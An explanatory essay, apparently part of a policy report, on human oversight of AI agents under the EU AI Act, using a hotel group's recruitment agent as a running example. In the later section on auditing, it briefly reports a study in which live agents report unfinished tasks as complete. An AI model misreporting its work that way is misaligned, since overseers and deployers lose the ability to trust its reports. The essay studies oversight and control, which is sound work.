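Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. After improvements to the model and its supervision, the agent did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. This is a single case, and newsroom staff may be more likely to try to trick a vending machine. But the people around an agent are part of its context, and the good results among Anthropic's staff did not carry over to a different group.

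### How a deployer becomes a provider

Suppose a hotel group buys an office agent to answer routine mail and book meeting rooms, and the vendor built the agent on another company's model. As Nannini and colleagues explain, the law treats the model and the agent separately. The model company has duties under the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The agent's vendor has the duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14, but only if the agent is high-risk. The model company therefore has no duty under Article 14 to make the agent possible to oversee, even though it did the most to shape the agent's behaviour.

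Six months later, a personnel manager connects the agent to the mailbox for job applications and asks it to suggest which applicants to invite for an interview. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so the legal position may change even though the software is the same.

Under Article 25(1), a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does one of the following:

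1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The supermarket did not become a provider by using its CV software for drivers, because that software was high-risk from the start. The hotel group, however, may count as a provider. It would then have to manage the agent's risks, write technical documentation and assess the agent's conformity, although it cannot retrain the model. The amended Article 25 entitles a new provider to some information and technical access from the original one. But under the 2024 text, the original provider did not have to help if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a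 high-risk one. The hotel group should check whether the current wording still contains that exception.

It is also unclear whether typing a new request into a general-purpose agent is enough to change its purpose. The European Commission planned to issue guidelines in 2026 on responsibilities along the supply chain, which should explain when each of the three conditions applies.

### What the vendor's documents decide

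Much depends on whether the agent was already high-risk when the vendor sold it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take a strict line on general-purpose systems. If a vendor presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies especially when such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, sales material and technical documentation all count. For the hotel group, the result might be:

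| What the vendor's documents contain | Is the agent high-risk when sold? | Who owes the provider's duties for recruitment? |
|---|---|---|
| "Suitable for any office task", with no consistent exclusion | Yes | The vendor |
| A clear exclusion of all high-risk uses in every document | No | The hotel group, if it has changed the purpose |
| An exclusion in the terms of service, but advertising that shows the agent screening CVs | Yes | The vendor |

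In the first and third cases, the vendor has duties for a setting it does not know. It would have to test the agent for recruitment at hotels, hospitals and building firms, and for every other high-risk use it failed to exclude. In the second case, the duties fall on a customer that knows its applicants but has little influence over the model. Most vendors will probably prefer the second case, since writing a careful exclusion costs far less than testing. The draft's general principles require vendors to describe the exclusion consistently, but not to block the use in the software.

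In the second case, the hotel group becomes the provider, so it must specify the intended purpose itself and then test the agent against it. This is an advantage, because private employers otherwise have no general duty to define the setting in which they use a system. Article 25 would fill that gap for the hotel group. But the group has to realise that it has become a provider, and a personnel manager who connects a mailbox is unlikely to think of Article 25.

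A vendor could challenge the Commission's reading by arguing that failing to exclude a use is not the same as intending it. Under the draft, a foreseeable high-risk use counts as intended unless the vendor has excluded it, even though reasonably foreseeable misuse falls outside the intended purpose. The Commission would presumably answer that "any office task" includes recruitment, which seems right for a vendor that advertises in those terms. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

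According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines also cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. On that reading, a vendor could not avoid the high-risk rules by having one agent read applications, another score them and a third write letters.

The Commission appears not to have adopted a final version of its guidelines on high-risk classification by early December 2026. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gives 23 July as the end of the consultation and warns that the text may change. A vendor's blog, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), reports that the Commission intended to finish by the end of the year. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects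 the final text before the high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027. Until then, a buyer should keep copies of the vendor's documents and advertising from the day of purchase, because this material may later determine who the provider was.

### The three layers for an agent

The people who grant an agent's access rights control its context, because its surroundings are mostly accounts, files and networks, rather than the terrain, buildings and people that surround a weapon.

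| Layer | Measures for the hotel group's agent | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Control by design | Train the model to refuse certain tasks; leave out a payment tool; build a log and a stop function | The model company and the vendor |
| Control by context | Choose which mailboxes, files and websites the agent can reach, what it may change there, and during which hours | The hotel group, within the options that the vendor built |
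| Control in use | Approve letters, interrupt a task, reverse an action | The recruiters on duty |

The hotel group may be able to control these surroundings more easily than an army can keep civilians out of a town. It can give the agent an account that opens the applications mailbox but not the payroll system. If the agent instead runs under the personnel manager's account, it can reach everything the manager can, including medical notes and salaries.

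A sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "do not open the payroll system", is a weaker measure because it works only if the model follows it. Nannini and colleagues want limits on an agent's privileges to be enforced outside the model, so that the access system blocks the action even if the model attempts it. They also consider the provider's most basic task to be a full inventory of what the agent can do, which data it moves, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. The hotel group needs such a list too, because the vendor does not know what the personnel manager has connected.

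Article 26 does not expressly require a deployer to restrict an agent's access. The hotel group must restrict access if the instructions specify it, and data protection law limits the group's use of personal data to what is necessary. Beyond that, the group can largely choose how narrowly to set the agent's permissions.

### When nobody can review every action

The hotel group receives 300 applications a day, and the agent takes 12 actions on each, such as opening a file, checking a certificate or looking up a free interview slot. That makes 3,600 actions a day. A reviewer who works for seven hours has seven seconds for each. The numbers are illustrative, but they show which layers can still do some good. The expected harm is

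$H = n\,p\,(1 - c)\,h$

Here $n$ is the number of actions, $p$ the share that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong actions that people stop in time, and $h$ the average harm from a wrong action that nobody stops.

With seven seconds for each action, $c$ will be close to zero for anything that takes reading. The hotel group can do little about $p$ either, because it depends mainly on the model and the vendor's product. But the group can limit $n$ and $h by restricting what the agent may do. If the agent can draft letters but not send them, a person has to review only 300 letters and has 84 seconds for each. Most of the other 3,300 actions then only read something or change a draft, which does little damage.

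Errors also add up over a long task. If each application takes 12 actions, 1% of actions are wrong and the errors are independent, about 11% of applications contain at least one error, since $1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 0.11$. An agent advertised as 99% accurate per step may therefore make a mistake with about one in nine applicants.

For the same reason, Boulanin and colleagues rely more on limiting the targets and surroundings of weapons that have to stop a salvo of missiles. Civilian users, unlike a missile defence crew, can often slow the system down. The hotel group can hold each rejection until the next morning without harming any applicant.

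The weapons report's other rule, that earlier control cannot replace control at the point of use, also applies. The vendor's standard permissions are like a limit that a weapons manufacturer programs without knowing the battlefield. Someone at the hotel group has to decide whether those permissions suit its own files and applicants.

Narrow permissions don't improve the agent's judgement, so an agent that stays within the right mailbox can still put the wrong people at the bottom of the list. Permissions that are harmless separately can also cause harm in combination. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) describes two agents in one organisation. One may read confidential deal documents, and the other may send messages to a trading desk. Each action is allowed, but information must not pass from the documents to the desk. At the hotel group, the equivalent would be one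 agent that reads sick notes and another that advises on promotions. The group would have to restrict the connection between them as well as each agent's access.

### Does Article 14 still work?

Legal papers from 2026 agree that agents are hard to reconcile with Article 14 but disagree about whether to change the law, the agents or the way people oversee them.

Gardhouse and colleagues would change the law. They argue that the Act suits systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and separate roles for the companies involved. Agents fit this description poorly, and they widen the gaps between what the model company, the vendor and the deployer know. The Act's approach to oversight also seems ill-suited to software that people buy so they don't have to supervise it.

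Nannini and colleagues take the existing law as fixed and ask whether agents can comply. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts after release in ways that nobody can trace. An agent may drift, for example, because its stored memories of earlier tasks change how it acts on later ones. Providers have difficulty saying which of these changes they anticipated and which amount to a substantial modification of the system. On this view, some agents have to be kept off the market, but Article 14 does not need to change.

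*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing how people oversee agents, developing the idea of anticipatory involvement that Baum and Laux set out earlier. Its main example is an agent that handles a research leader's mail and declines meetings for sensible reasons, such as a full diary. Over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader could prevent this by approving every reply, but then the agent would save little work. Reviewing the totals later would reveal the pattern only after the students had missed their meetings.

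Baum and colleagues propose that the leader write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It covers the agent's purposes, what it may do and with which data, the considerations it should weigh, and the conditions under which it must hand a case to a person. Afterwards, the leader inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda for the next round. The limits on actions and data are control by context, and handing over a case adds control in use. The considerations help only if the model takes them into account, so they depend on control by design.

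The authors argue that this is compatible with Article 14. For instance, inspecting the agent's conduct helps overseers monitor it, and the rules for handing over cases help them intervene. They present the agenda as an addition to supervision during use, which Article 14 still requires. They also think writing the agenda could be part of the deployer's duties under Article 26.

### Trying the proposal on the hotel group

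The hotel group's agenda might limit the agent to kitchen and reception jobs, give it one mailbox, forbid it to count career breaks against applicants, and require any application with a foreign certificate to go to a recruiter. The limits on job types and the mailbox are easy to enforce and check. The rule on foreign certificates is also manageable, as long as the software recognises them.

Suppose the agent offers interviews mainly at seven in the morning, because the managers' calendars are free then, and parents of small children drop out. Each invitation looks sensible on its own, and nobody thought to write a rule about interview times. The inspection at the end of the week reveals the pattern, and the group adds a rule. The rule helps next week's applicants, but the parents who dropped out have lost their chance unless someone contacts them again. The proposal therefore works best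 for risks that people can foresee and actions they can still reverse after an inspection.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge another danger, that a company might keep an agenda and inspection records for show. An auditor can check for this using their definition, under which a system "tracks" a reason if it would behave differently if the reason were different. The auditor can take a test copy of the agent, delete the rule on career breaks and run the same applications again. If the shortlist does not change even for people with long breaks, either the agent never counted breaks against anyone or the rule has no effect, and the auditor can reverse the rule to find out which.

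The auditor should not rely on the agent's own reports for this. Baum and colleagues cite a study of live agents by Shapira and co-authors that lists eleven kinds of failure, including reporting unfinished tasks as complete.

The log may also help less than it seems. Janssen argues that an ordinary list of actions cannot prove that a human was able to intervene. Proving this requires a record of who had the authority to stop the action and how long they had to do it. For example, if the agent sends a rejection at 2 a.m. after a 30-minute delay, the log may show that there was half an hour to object, even though every recruiter was asleep. Janssen has designed an experiment to test whether experts can answer such questions from different kinds of records, but has not yet reported results.

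The proposal also needs more work before deployers can use it widely. Baum and colleagues cover only a single person who supervises one or more agents, not institutions, several people who share oversight, or agents that negotiate with one another. Most deployers of high-risk systems are institutions. At the hotel group, the personnel manager might write the agenda, the IT department set the permissions and a recruiter inspect the results, and each could assume that the others had noticed the early interviews.

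The paper leaves open whether writing an agenda could make a deployer a provider under Article 25. If it could, a company that limited its agent might take on more duties than one that set no limits. The Commission could prevent this by stating in its guidelines on Article 25 that narrowing an agent's access is not, by itself, a substantial modification.

Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet the conditions of their proposal. If a high-risk agent needs such oversight but does not meet the conditions, they want companies to postpone using it. They do not claim that using it anyway would always breach Article 14, since the measures the article requires depend on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. For the hotel group, postponing could mean limiting the agent to meeting rooms and mail until the group can inspect how the agent treats applicants.

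### Taking a model off the internet

A developer can also restrict the context in which its own systems run before it sells them. Suppose an AI company trains its most capable models without live internet access and regularly tests whether that restriction works. The company has a central system that can stop a model's output within 30 seconds of a halt order. It also reviews each model before its staff may use it, and again before release.

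The lack of internet access is control by context, because it limits what a model can reach, whatever the model has learned. The halt order is control in use. A model that takes two actions a second completes 60 in thirty seconds, and someone first has to notice the problem and give the order. The lack of internet access still limits the model during that delay. The reviews resemble the new decision a careful deployer would make before extending a system to another site, because each stage brings the model into contact with different people and systems.

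Articles 14 and 26 would not require any of this, since they govern high-risk systems on the market and in use, not research models in training. Most customers also cannot copy all of it. The hotel group's agent has to send and receive mail, so it needs a list of permitted connections instead of a complete ban. The group can still copy the tests by regularly checking that the agent's account cannot open the payroll system.

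### When one company holds all three layers

Such a developer can tighten its limits quickly because it builds the models, runs the computers and employs the people who can stop them. Many vendors of agents have similar control because they host the agent on their own servers, decide which tools it has, and can change or stop it for every customer at once. They have far more control after the sale than a manufacturer whose machine has left the factory. On this view, the problem of missing context is exaggerated, because the provider never fully hands the system over.

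EU lawmakers have already relied on this kind of control in one area. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), new prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, including a ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The amending regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union extends this ban to systems not intended for that purpose if they foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. Recital 12 lists usage restrictions and abuse detection among the possible measures, and mentions providers that keep effective control through a platform or web interface. A vendor of office agents could use the same methods to detect and block CV screening, but the draft guidelines on classification let the vendor rely on consistent documents instead.

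The argument is convincing for a company that uses its own agent, because the company is both provider and deployer and knows its own offices. It is weaker for the hotel group's vendor, which can switch off a tool but does not know that the managers' calendars favour early interviews. To find out, the vendor would have to read its customers' mail and personnel files, which most customers would refuse and data protection law would restrict. If the hotel group runs a model it can download freely on its own computers, no vendor can switch off anything.

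Supervision is also split in many of these cases. The AI Office supervises an agent when the same corporate group provides both the agent and its underlying model, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure and some systems provided by police and financial institutions. National authorities still supervise deployers outside that group. If the hotel group bought such an agent, the AI Office would supervise the vendor and a national authority would supervise the hotel group.

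When one company controls everything, the AI Office can demand access to the system, inspect the premises and make the company's own commitments binding, which could include a promise to keep an agent away from certain data. But a national authority that suspects the vendor of breaking the rules has to ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The hotel group's agent, at 3,600 actions a day, would take more than 400,000 actions in that time, so the group should be ready to withdraw the agent's access itself.
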